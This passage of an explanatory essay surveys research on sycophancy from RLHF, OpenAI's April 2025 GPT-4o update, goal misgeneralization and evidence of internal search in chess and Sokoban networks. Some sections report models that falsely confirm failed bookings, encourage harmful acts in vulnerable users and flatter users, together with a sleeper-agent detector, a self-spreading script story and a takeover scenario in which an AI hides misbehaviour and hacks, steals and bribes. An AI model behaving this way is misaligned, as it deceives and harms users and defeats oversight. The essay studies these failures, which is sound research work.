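The researchers then added a critic, played by the same model, which argued against each solution and received whatever share of the votes the solution lost. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to the answer checker's result, and the policy kept that accuracy for much longer. But the critic could mislead the judge too. The judge was biased toward long text, so the critic won on almost every problem until the researchers limited the length of its critiques.

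The experiment shows that an evaluator can have all the relevant text and still become less reliable as training goes on. The judge was a model, and nobody tested whether the solutions would fool people in the same way.

### Why agreement grows

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. Users judge answers to their own, and often like being told that they are right. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when training increases it, starting from the exp(β·r) reweighting of the four-response example, where β = 1/τ. Suppose a user states something false and the untrained policy agrees with probability p. Training changes that probability by

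p · (1 − p) · (m1 − m0) / Z

where m1 is the average of exp(β·r) over the answers that agree, m0 is the same average over the answers that don't, and Z is the average over all answers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the untrained policy agrees with the user 20% of the time, and that agreeing answers score 0.7 and corrections score 0.5. Training raises agreement to 40% at β = 5 and to 65% at β = 10. If the untrained policy had agreed only 1% of the time, training at β = 5 would raise agreement to just 2.7%, because there would be little agreement to amplify.

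When optimization is light, sycophancy grows if agreeing answers score higher on average. Under heavy optimization, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase it, even if corrections score higher on average. Best-of-n sampling amplifies sycophancy under a similar condition. In the researchers' experiments, reward gaps between agreeing and corrective answers were common and shifted behavior in every configuration they tried.

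The derivation describes an ideal policy, which a real network can only approximate, but it requires no assumptions about the policy's goals or whether the policy performs search.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind much of ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them toward impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had held sycophancy in check. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

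Human approval failed twice in this case, first as a training signal for the model and then as evidence that contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' response. Two days after the release was complete, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

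OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes, so its explanation of the cause is an interpretation. Its account does show that the proxy can mislead developers as well as raters.

### Lying about bookings, and picking out gullible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when thumbs ratings are the only reward. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on ratings from users simulated by language models. They repeatedly collected conversations, sorted them by rating and adjusted the model toward the well-rated ones.

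In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, people described a temptation such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage it.

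Even when only 2% of the simulated therapy users were vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. After training, the model scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

A policy can single out gullible people without having a strategy for doing so. Each conversation began with a description of the user that hinted at gullibility or independence, so training could strengthen encouragement after descriptions of gullible users and sound advice after descriptions of independent ones. The formula for sycophancy also applies to each prompt separately, so the satisfied majority doesn't offset the effect on the rest. Unlike ChatGPT's references to goblins, the habit hardly spread to other prompts, presumably because the independent users rated it badly.

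The obvious safeguards only partly worked. Adding safety data had little effect on the harmful therapy advice, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often reduced the bad behavior, but in the booking task it led the model to switch from falsely confirming bookings to discouraging the trip, which is subtler.

The study's main weakness is its simulated users. The researchers concede that some of the simulated reactions are unrealistic, but argue that the results would hold even if only a small minority of real users reacted that way.

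### Can a policy mislead with no aim to mislead?

A policy misleads if its outputs leave people with false beliefs. It aims to mislead if it produces those outputs because they will have that effect. To have this aim, a policy needs some information about what is true and about what the evaluator will believe, but it doesn't need to perform a search. The self-copying programs that "played dead" in Ofria's test misled him without either kind of information.

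Because of the flaw in the QuALITY experiment, the policy couldn't tell which answer was right in most training examples, so training can't have been rewarding it for hiding an answer it knew. At most, it could have learned to bluff. In the reproduction by Chandna and colleagues, the policy always chose B, which also looks like a habit, since a policy that chose its answers to persuade would presumably pick whichever one was easier to defend. Yet Wen's evaluators approved about 70% of the wrong answers from the policy trained with this reward model.

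The booking model is a harder case because it could see the error message when it claimed success. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of intent by having a model trained on the therapy conversations write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, and sometimes expressed willingness to deceive the user for the user's own benefit. Explicitly harmful motives were rare. The researchers call this motivated reasoning but decline to draw firm conclusions, since written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produces an answer. They hadn't used written reasoning during training, so training can't have rewarded the justifications. This is consistent with a habit that the model justifies afterwards, but the model could also have an aim that its written reasoning misdescribes.

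Of these tests, only the one by Wen and colleagues examined a model's internal activity. The detector they used had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code when it saw a trigger. On the RLHF-trained model, the detector did little better than chance. This may be because the model had no deceptive aim to find, or because the detector only works on deliberately built sleeper agents, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

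A better test would change what the evaluator can check without retraining the policy. For example, researchers could convince the programming model that its evaluator would run all the official tests, or the booking model that the user could see the error message. A policy with a fixed habit would keep writing tangled programs and false confirmations. A policy that aimed at approval would change its behavior, and one that aimed to mislead would look for a lie that the evaluator still couldn't catch. None of these experiments included such a test. Wen's team switched from the training reward to human evaluators, but the two had similar weaknesses, so either a habit or an aim would have carried over. Højmark and colleagues did make this kind of change to models' beliefs about their grader, and the late o3 checkpoint adapted, but they were testing for reward-seeking.

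The lack of such tests should limit what readers infer from the word "deception" in this literature. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which Fluri co-wrote, argues that many studies of humanlike misbehavior in AI need better evidence before they can support critical safety decisions. For the models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in these studies, learned habits explain the results with fewer assumptions than deception does. That inference is weaker for larger models, which know much more about evaluators and may adapt to them.

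## Can a policy that follows learned rules cause serious harm?

Learned habits can explain a false booking confirmation or a program that passes only the easy tests. Researchers who worry about AI disasters usually imagine a more capable system, and from 2019 many pictured a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective. In two posts, one from late 2019 and one from January 2020, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this picture was too narrow.

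### Malign generalization

In the first post, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Barnett objects to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer, which requires a search guided by an explicitly represented objective. Humans are the usual example of mesa-optimizers, since evolution produced them and they pursue their own goals, but Barnett thinks very little human behavior fits the definition. By his estimate, the brain weighs at most three or four alternatives before it acts, and heuristics have already largely determined what it will do.

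His other objection uses an environment he designed, Keys and Chests. An agent moves through a maze, collecting keys to open chests, and is rewarded only for opening chests. If keys are scarce in training, going to the nearest key is a good rule. A simple feedforward network, in which information passes once from input to output, could follow a wall until a key came into view and then head for it. In a maze full of keys, the same network would look like a planner whose goal was to collect keys.

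Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) later built this environment for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a feedforward network on mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying. A rule of moving toward anything that looks like a key easily explains this mistake, which a planner with an accurate model of the maze wouldn't make.

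Barnett proposed that researchers worry about "malign generalization", a term he credits to Hjalmar Wijk. It describes a system that is trained for one thing but does another in use, with results so bad that people would have preferred it to fail completely. The term applies regardless of what happens inside the system.

The choice of term affects safety research. If dangerous systems all contain an explicit objective, researchers can try to find it in the weights and check it. That method would miss a dangerous network that has no such objective. Rohin Shah, whose conversation with Barnett had prompted the post, distinguished three worries. The broadest is that a system generalizes badly in any way, and the narrowest is that it contains an explicit search, world model and utility function. Shah wanted people to test their proposals against the one in between, a system that behaves as if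 it had the wrong goal, whatever its mechanism. A co-author of the 2019 paper was also happy to stop describing such systems as optimizers, as long as people kept the claim that their goals can differ from the reward.

Another reader asked for a realistic example of malign generalization without a mesa-optimizer. Barnett admitted that he hadn't adequately argued that point.

### The lander and the red crater

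In his second post, Barnett tried to supply the example by describing an agent built like a switch statement, a piece of code that checks which of several cases applies and runs the instructions for that case. The agent works out what state the world is in, carries out the actions listed for that state, and repeats.

His illustration uses Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which an agent fires thrusters to land on a pad. Two flags mark the real pad, but in training every pad is also red, and the agent learns to go by the color. Its rules might be these:

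| Position of the red ground | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

If the real pads are blue and some crater is red, the lander flies competently to the crater. Better information about the terrain wouldn't help, because the lander already locates the red ground correctly. Barnett conceded that "catastrophic" was a strong word for this, since the lander still touches down safely, though in the wrong place.

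In the first of two replies, Hubinger said he thought Barnett was describing ordinary optimization, with a switch statement selecting the objective. Such an objective seemed natural to him and simple enough for researchers to find inside a network. He worried more about an agent whose own optimization changes its objective, which could be very hard to untangle.

Barnett answered that one can make up an objective for anything. Suppose someone has instructions to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One could say that this person maximizes a strange function of careers and coin flips, but the two instructions explain the behavior better. The lander example supports Barnett's point because the lander's table lists thruster settings and contains no objectives to switch between.

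Hubinger's second reply is more important. He accepted that toy agents could go wrong in this way, but it seemed to him that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk need optimization. He remained pretty uncertain.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher in the discussion, had a similar doubt. A large enough lookup table could in principle do anything, but he expected bundles of heuristics to lose to agents that search at least as much as humans do. He asked why humans evolved to search over actions if heuristics worked equally well.

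Barnett had allowed his agent to call powerful subroutines, such as one that proves a theorem or one that computes the fastest route to Paris. In the thread *Computing the fastest route to Paris doesn’t involve search?*, Kokotajlo objected that finding a route is a search. Barnett replied that the failure came from the outer structure, which decided when to call the search, and not from the search itself. Kokotajlo withdrew the objection, saying he had thought Barnett meant agents with no internal search at all.

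Barnett was right that a system can do harm even when its search doesn't have a bad objective. A route finder can work perfectly and still take someone to the wrong city if a crude rule chose the destination. But his reply doesn't answer Hubinger's second point, because the most capable version of his agent gets some of its power from search. His example leaves open whether a system with no search anywhere could do serious harm.

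### A coin that is always on the right

Langosco and colleagues tested this kind of failure most thoroughly in the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. The researchers trained the agent, a feedforward network that sees only the screen, on many varied computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, against a wall.

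They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward specified.

The policy had learned a flawed stand-in for reaching the coin, which was to go right. Going right had always led to the coin in training, but it stopped doing so in the new levels. This isn't specification gaming, because the reward was correct and the agent earned little of it there.

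Like the Lego-stacking arm, the agent had trained with a critic. The critic's estimates of future reward were highest next to the wall at the end, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The researchers then made the wall permeable. A policy seeking the situations that the critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. This behavior fits a habit of moving right while avoiding obstacles, although the researchers didn't check whether the network was performing search internally and say that their work doesn't address mesa-optimization.

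To separate goal misgeneralization from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of a path τ that the policy takes:

p_agent(τ) = sum over goals R of p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over fixed policies d of p(τ | d) · η(d)

The test compares two probabilities of the policy's path. The first assumes the policy is pursuing some goal and averages over possible goals with prior weights η. The second is the path's probability under policies described without any goal. If the policy earns little reward in the new setting and the first probability is larger on average, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid world, a policy that always went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent by this test. A policy that had memorized one path, and got stuck when it started elsewhere, had a probability of 0.07. The test uses only behavior, so a policy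 with a simple rule for reaching one corner can count as an agent without searching.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They say a model misgeneralizes its goal if it could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behavior fits some other goal. They state that the model doesn't need to represent a goal internally or search for ways to reach one.

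One of their cases shows why competence can make matters worse. An agent in a 3D world had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed every time. It gained points for correct visits and lost points for wrong ones. In training, a partner bot that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, even though its inputs included its past rewards. It did far worse than a policy that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which usually does no harm.

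In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent also came to pursue the right goal after it kept learning on the new levels without any reward information. But designers who vary the training have to know which feature matters. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features of the world stay fixed during training, such as the absence of a major war, and nobody can vary them all. They also acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are evidence that goal misgeneralization happens but not of how often it does.

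### A predictor that writes a script

A policy can also do harm through people who act on its output. Veedrac argues this in the essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, using a story about a machine that predicts text and has no wants. The machine has no memory between runs, and each pass through the network allows it the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought.

Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. The owner asks for a better way, and it writes a short script that does three things:

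1. It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, it asks a fresh copy of the model for code that carries the idea out.
3. It runs the code.

This can happen even if no part of the model has the goal of making paperclips. The model only has to recognize that such programs exist and that one would be a good answer to the question. The owner reads the script but doesn't run it.

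Veedrac then considers what would have happened otherwise. The script might have crashed or placed some unwanted orders. Or some of the copies might have noticed that they were badly coordinated, added error handling, spread to other computers, started a shared record of results and shut down the less organized copies. The whole system would then pursue paperclips relentlessly, although the model inside it would be the same text predictor. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being very good at general tasks, because that makes dangerous things easy to reach, and agents are only the most effective of those things.

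The early part of the story is more convincing than the later part. A capable predictor could plausibly write the script, but the script would lead to a self-improving swarm only if a long series of improvisations all worked. The swarm also searches, because it tries many programs, records the results and keeps the better ones. The story therefore shows how a model that doesn't search could become part of a larger system that does. Even the first step may involve some foresight, because Veedrac grants that the model had some conception of what the program would do.

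A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* calls the idea that agency and optimization power are independent "clearly false for any reasonable definitions". Veedrac partly concedes this, acknowledging that an agent that wanted the script to run would have kept pressing the owner until he ran it. A system with no such aim is therefore safer, and people can more easily choose not to use its output.

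That choice now matters less than it did when Veedrac wrote the essay. Coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex are built around a loop in which a model writes a command, software runs it, often without a person reading it first, and the result goes back to the model. In such a loop, a harmful output can take effect without anyone deciding to act on it.

### How far each route goes

According to these arguments, a policy could do serious harm without internal search by repeating a small fault a great many times, acting competently in a situation its training didn't prepare it for, or producing something that people or programs carry out.

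The least demanding way for a policy to cause serious harm is to repeat the same mistake many times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a medical chatbot has ten million conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one out of 10,000. That is 1,000 conversations with dangerous advice every day. Every copy of the policy has the same fault, whereas different human doctors make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues add that if many AI systems depend on the same fixed features of the world, a change in one feature could make a few systems fail, and their failures could change the world enough to make others fail.

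A learned habit doesn't adapt when people try to remove it, which limits the harm it can cause. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update within days. A learned habit does the most damage when people are slow to notice it or when they like it.

A policy that acts competently in the wrong situation can do permanent damage before anyone reacts. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cleared the whole forest, and it learned to leave some trees standing only after a long period with almost no reward. When the researchers set the regrowth rate to zero for an empty forest, the trees never came back.

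The severity of such a failure depends on what the policy controls. The lander's rules would do no damage in a simulation but would cause the loss of a real spacecraft. However, the policy can only use skills it already has, and it won't resist being switched off unless resisting is one of its learned habits.

The last route can cause the most harm, because the only limit is what the person or program acting on the output can do. A correct recipe for a poison is dangerous whether or not the system that wrote it had any aim. However, a person or program outside the policy then has to choose the goal, run the script or correct the plan when it fails, and may be doing the searching that the policy doesn't do.

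### Where search seems necessary

Shah and colleagues illustrate catastrophic risk with a story whose details they consider quite implausible. Developers train an AI to write changes to software, and it ends up pursuing clicks on the button that accepts its changes. It learns from the internet that its developers would shut it down if it misbehaved, so it waits until it can act unnoticed. Then it hacks into other computers to run copies of itself, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click the button. Their definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require search, but this AI seems to need it, because it has to think of a plan that training never rewarded, arrange the steps and stay ahead of people who would stop it.

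New obstacles are a problem for a policy whose rules cover only situations like those in training. Learned rules can still work in more situations than one might expect; for example, neural networks can play strong chess without explicit search. When a familiar method fails, a system that can generate alternatives and compare their consequences can try something else.

A plan is difficult for a rule-follower when its early steps look useless or costly and pay off only after the later ones. Length alone doesn't make a plan difficult. The CoinRun agent finishes long levels by reacting to one obstacle at a time, and each resembles obstacles it has practiced on. But ten steps with five options each allow almost ten million sequences, and if training never happened to reward the right one, or useful parts of it, the policy has no learned habit to follow. The 2019 toy model of mesa-optimization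 favors search for a similar reason.

The argument that search matters is strongest when someone is trying to stop the system. A reader of Barnett's first post compared three prisoners. Alice thinks about escaping all the time, Bob thinks about it for an hour a day, and Carol never plans to escape but would walk out through an open door. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail at once, a probability of 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. That calculation doesn't apply to Alice and Bob, who would work to make all five layers fail together.

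Selection can also defeat a defense without any planning, as when Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to "play dead" during his test. But the test never changed, and the programs had many generations to get past it. If a security team changes its methods after each attempt, a learned habit doesn't have that much time to adapt, unless the policy keeps training against the team.

The reader's main point was that Bob spends 23 hours a day much as Carol does, reading and talking to people, but poses about the same escape risk as Alice. A system could likewise run on habit almost all the time and still be dangerous because of the small part of its behavior that comes from planning.

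## Do trained neural networks search internally?

Bob, the prisoner, is dangerous because he spends an hour a day planning. Whether a trained policy does anything comparable depends on what gradient descent tends to produce, and for several years people argued about this mostly on theoretical grounds.

### Short programs and fast programs

Besides their toy model, Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training might favor search because a searcher is compact. Gradient descent tends toward simple solutions, and a searcher needs only a procedure for finding good responses and a criterion for recognizing them.

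John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued this more strongly. He considered a policy much like the one Turner describes, a collection of habits triggered by different situations and leading toward whatever was correlated with reward in training. He thought one could probably rule out such a policy, because a search with a simple objective encodes a policy much more compactly.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) replies that compactness is the wrong criterion. The usual formal measure of compactness is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given behavior. This measure ignores how long the program takes to run. For example, one of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items.

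Developers fix the size of a neural network's computation before training it. In the essay's example, the network has at most 50 steps in a row, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Gradient descent then looks for the weights that do best within those limits, and a network that searches uses some of its computation on every option it rejects. A network that examined 100 plans separately could use at most a hundredth of its computation on each. The 2019 toy model includes the training effort needed to build a searcher, but not the computing time the search then uses.

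The reply assumes that gradient descent has little preference for functions with short descriptions, and that the task has regularities that heuristics can exploit. One reader objected to the first assumption, arguing that far more weight settings produce simple behaviors than complicated ones, so training that starts from random weights will tend to find simple ones. The essay's author answered that gradient descent favors functions with a low norm, a measure of size, and that such functions need not have short descriptions. The second assumption fails in randomly generated mazes, which offer no shortcuts, and there the author thought training might well produce a searcher.

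Part of the disagreement was about the word "search". The author used it to mean evaluating many candidates and returning the best. Wentworth used it to mean any general method that accepts a broad class of problems and returns good solutions. He pointed out that people spend most of their effort on a hard problem thinking about subproblems and analogies, which the author would call "not very search-like". Another reader expected trained networks to fall in between, with many learned heuristics that make a search more efficient.

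If search means generating options, scoring them and picking one, an experiment has to find all three steps to show that a network searches.

### How a network can look ahead without a search routine

A 2024 chess result seems at first to support the essay's argument. Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish. The network plays without a separate program searching through moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes such networks as arguably approaching grandmaster strength.

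A network can use its layers to look ahead even if nobody wrote a search routine for it. Each layer works on the results of the layers before it. In a chess network, an early layer might compute which squares each piece can reach. A middle layer could use this to detect that, after a certain knight move and the obvious reply, a rook would give checkmate. A later layer could use that result to make the knight move more likely. The number of layers limits how many such steps can follow one another, but a single layer can work on several lines of play at once.

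Researchers have to look inside a network to learn whether it searches internally. They work mainly with its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple classifier to predict something, such as a future move, from the activations | The information is present | Whether the network uses it |
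| Intervention | Change or delete some activations and run the rest of the network | The network uses whatever they changed | How the network arrived at it |
| Reading the weights | Work out what the connections between parts of the network do | How the computation works, potentially on every input | Whatever they can't interpret, which in large networks is most of it |

A network could pass the first two tests without searching. It might recognize a familiar pattern, retrieve the usual continuation of such positions and use it to influence its move. A probe would find the continuation and an intervention would show that it affected the move, even though the network had not considered any alternatives or scored any continuation.

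### Leela looks ahead, and sometimes ignores the result

Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built like AlphaZero, without the outside search that Leela normally combines with it. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess with a single pass per move. They note that Ruoss's network is similar in architecture and strength, so it may have learned to look ahead too.

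"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts from 900,000 Lichess puzzles and keeps about 22,500 that Leela solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. In a typical puzzle, the player sacrifices a piece, the opponent captures it, and the player follows up with a decisive move. The paper tests whether Leela represents the follow-up before it chooses the sacrifice.

They made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example with one piece added or removed, choosing changes that affected Leela's move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original position while substituting activations from the altered one, one square and one layer at a time. The square where the follow-up move would land mattered far more than most. On average, substituting its activations in the tenth layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough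 to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The most important of the 61 squares that played no special part in the puzzle had less than a third as large an effect, measured in log odds.

They also found a component that carries information from the follow-up move's square back to the first move's square. Deleting that connection, one of about 1.5 million of its kind, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted where the follow-up would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

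This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead on difficult puzzles. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares several lines of play, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela gives a probability of around one half. Disrupting the square of one move's follow-up often made Leela more likely to choose the other move. That suggests the network considers both lines, but part of the effect is automatic, because the move probabilities add up to 100% and lowering one raises the others.

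Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, though the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low. The mechanism varied with the pattern of captures, and Leela seemed to handle positions that lead to checkmate differently from others. Cruz concluded that the experiments couldn't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

The most recent work on Leela confirms that it looks ahead but weakens what one can infer from this. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) used the logit lens, which shows the move the network would play if it stopped after a given layer. In thousands of puzzles, many of them checkmates in two, an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. The paper repeated the 2024 tests on 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, though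 some effects were smaller. The probe, for instance, reached up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles Leela solved.

The network had found the winning line but played something else. In 68% of cases it replaced the solution with a quiet move, and late layers generally gave more weight to safety than earlier ones. The researchers then altered the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles whose solutions it had dropped. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

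Leela also has an output that estimates who will win. When the researchers applied it to the positions after each move, it scored the correct move higher than the one Leela chose in 97% of the forgotten puzzles. Whatever the policy computes internally, it doesn't reliably pick the move with the best win estimate.

The forgotten puzzles show a failure to generalize, not a Goodhart failure, because the training measure favored the right moves. Leela's policy learns to match how often an outside search visits each move, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, it put 93% of its visits, on average, on the right move. Such positions had probably never come up in training, and a preference for safe play that usually works overrode a correct calculation. The team found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the experiments on causes in only one.

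### Planning in a box-pushing game

Leela's training particularly favored learning look-ahead because it consisted of imitating a search. Sokoban is a better test of whether ordinary reinforcement learning produces look-ahead. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that plays Sokoban well after model-free training, the kind of training Turner's argument covers. The network applies three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move. It solves more levels when given extra time at the start, as one would expect of a planner.

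In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues counted a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. They trained probes to identify, for each square, the direction in which the network would later push a box off it. Together, the probes' outputs traced routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked.

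Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long route, and added the probes' directions to the network's activations to make it plan the long one. When they changed the third layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random directions of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. These figures are good evidence that the network forms plans and follows them. To argue that it also evaluates plans, they relied on examples in which it seemed to reject a bad route.

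In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They found strong evidence of plans, including a probe that predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. They found very limited evidence of search. The network sometimes dropped one plan for another, but they saw no sign that it held several at once. They also couldn't locate any representation of a plan's value, and the benefit of extra thinking time didn't track how much work a standard search algorithm needed for the same level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense.

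The network also sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although each step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Its plan improved faster during these walks than at other times, and about 75% of the early ones disappeared when the network was forced to wait six steps first. The compute argument assumes a fixed amount of computation for each decision, but an agent that can delay a decision, as this network did, can do more computation before making it.

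### Reading the planning algorithm from the weights

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping group, reached a different conclusion about search. The researchers worked out much of the algorithm directly from the weights. The network stores its plan in channels, which are grids of numbers that match the board. Most channels stand for a direction, so a high number on a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right. Of the 96 channels, 59 hold paths. Erasing these channels' memory from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by about 58%, compared with about 11% for the other 37.

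The network builds a plan in four stages, which overlap in time:

1. It marks squares next to the boxes and targets as possible beginnings and ends of a path.
2. Its weights extend each path a little further on every pass, straight ahead if possible and around a corner if not.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over.
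4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

The researchers confirmed the last stage on a level with two equally good routes. The network normally settled on one quickly, but when they deleted the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both stayed active. They also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

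Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that this network is a mesa-optimizer that acts as an agent. The network does generate alternatives and choose among them, but it is less clear whether it scores them. The researchers compare the numbers in the channels to estimates of value, because targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But these numbers don't depend on the length of the path, even though every step reduces the reward. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects to its target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one.

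I would call this a search with a crude score. The network tests whether a route is open and then, in effect, runs a race between routes. This is good enough for Sokoban, and its difference from the training reward does little harm. The algorithm seems typical of this kind of network, since the main mechanisms also appeared in four others trained from different random starting points. These findings are the best evidence so far that model-free training can produce internal search, and they go against the tentative conclusion of 2024.

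It also shows a weakness of probes. The earlier Sokoban probes gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan, so interventions based on them controlled the agent less reliably than interventions on the path channels. For the agent's own movements, interventions succeeded 21% of the time with the probe and 53% with the channels.

### Does this carry over to other networks?

Researchers' findings did not quite match what either side of the theoretical dispute predicted, and came closest to a mix of learned heuristics and search. Leela threw away a checkmate it had already found, which a single compact search with a simple objective would not have done. Another network paced in circles while its plan improved, so it was not just a collection of quick reactions.

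Both games also reward looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge this about chess. Sokoban resembles the mazes for which the 2022 essay made an exception, because its levels are randomly generated and its mistakes can be irreversible. Its layout also suits the recurrent network, because each square of the board has its own place in the network's memory. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but consider it an open question whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

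Evidence from outside such games is more limited. Turner co-wrote a 2023 study of a maze-solving network, but the 2024 Sokoban paper groups it with work that mostly looks for representations of states or concepts rather than plans. In the best-known case from language models, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes ahead when it writes verse. Choosing a rhyme in advance shows look-ahead, but a model could do that by recalling one suitable word, without scoring several. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the explanations in this research rest on measured effects and hold only for the prompt studied, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input.

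Like Leela, language models sometimes seem to override a correct answer. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which a model's middle layers contained the right answer but its late layers replaced it, in one case because of misleading examples in the prompt and in another because of sycophancy. A model that gives a sycophantic answer may therefore have computed the correct one first. Today's reasoning models can also search in the text they write before answering, which these methods all miss because it happens outside the weights.

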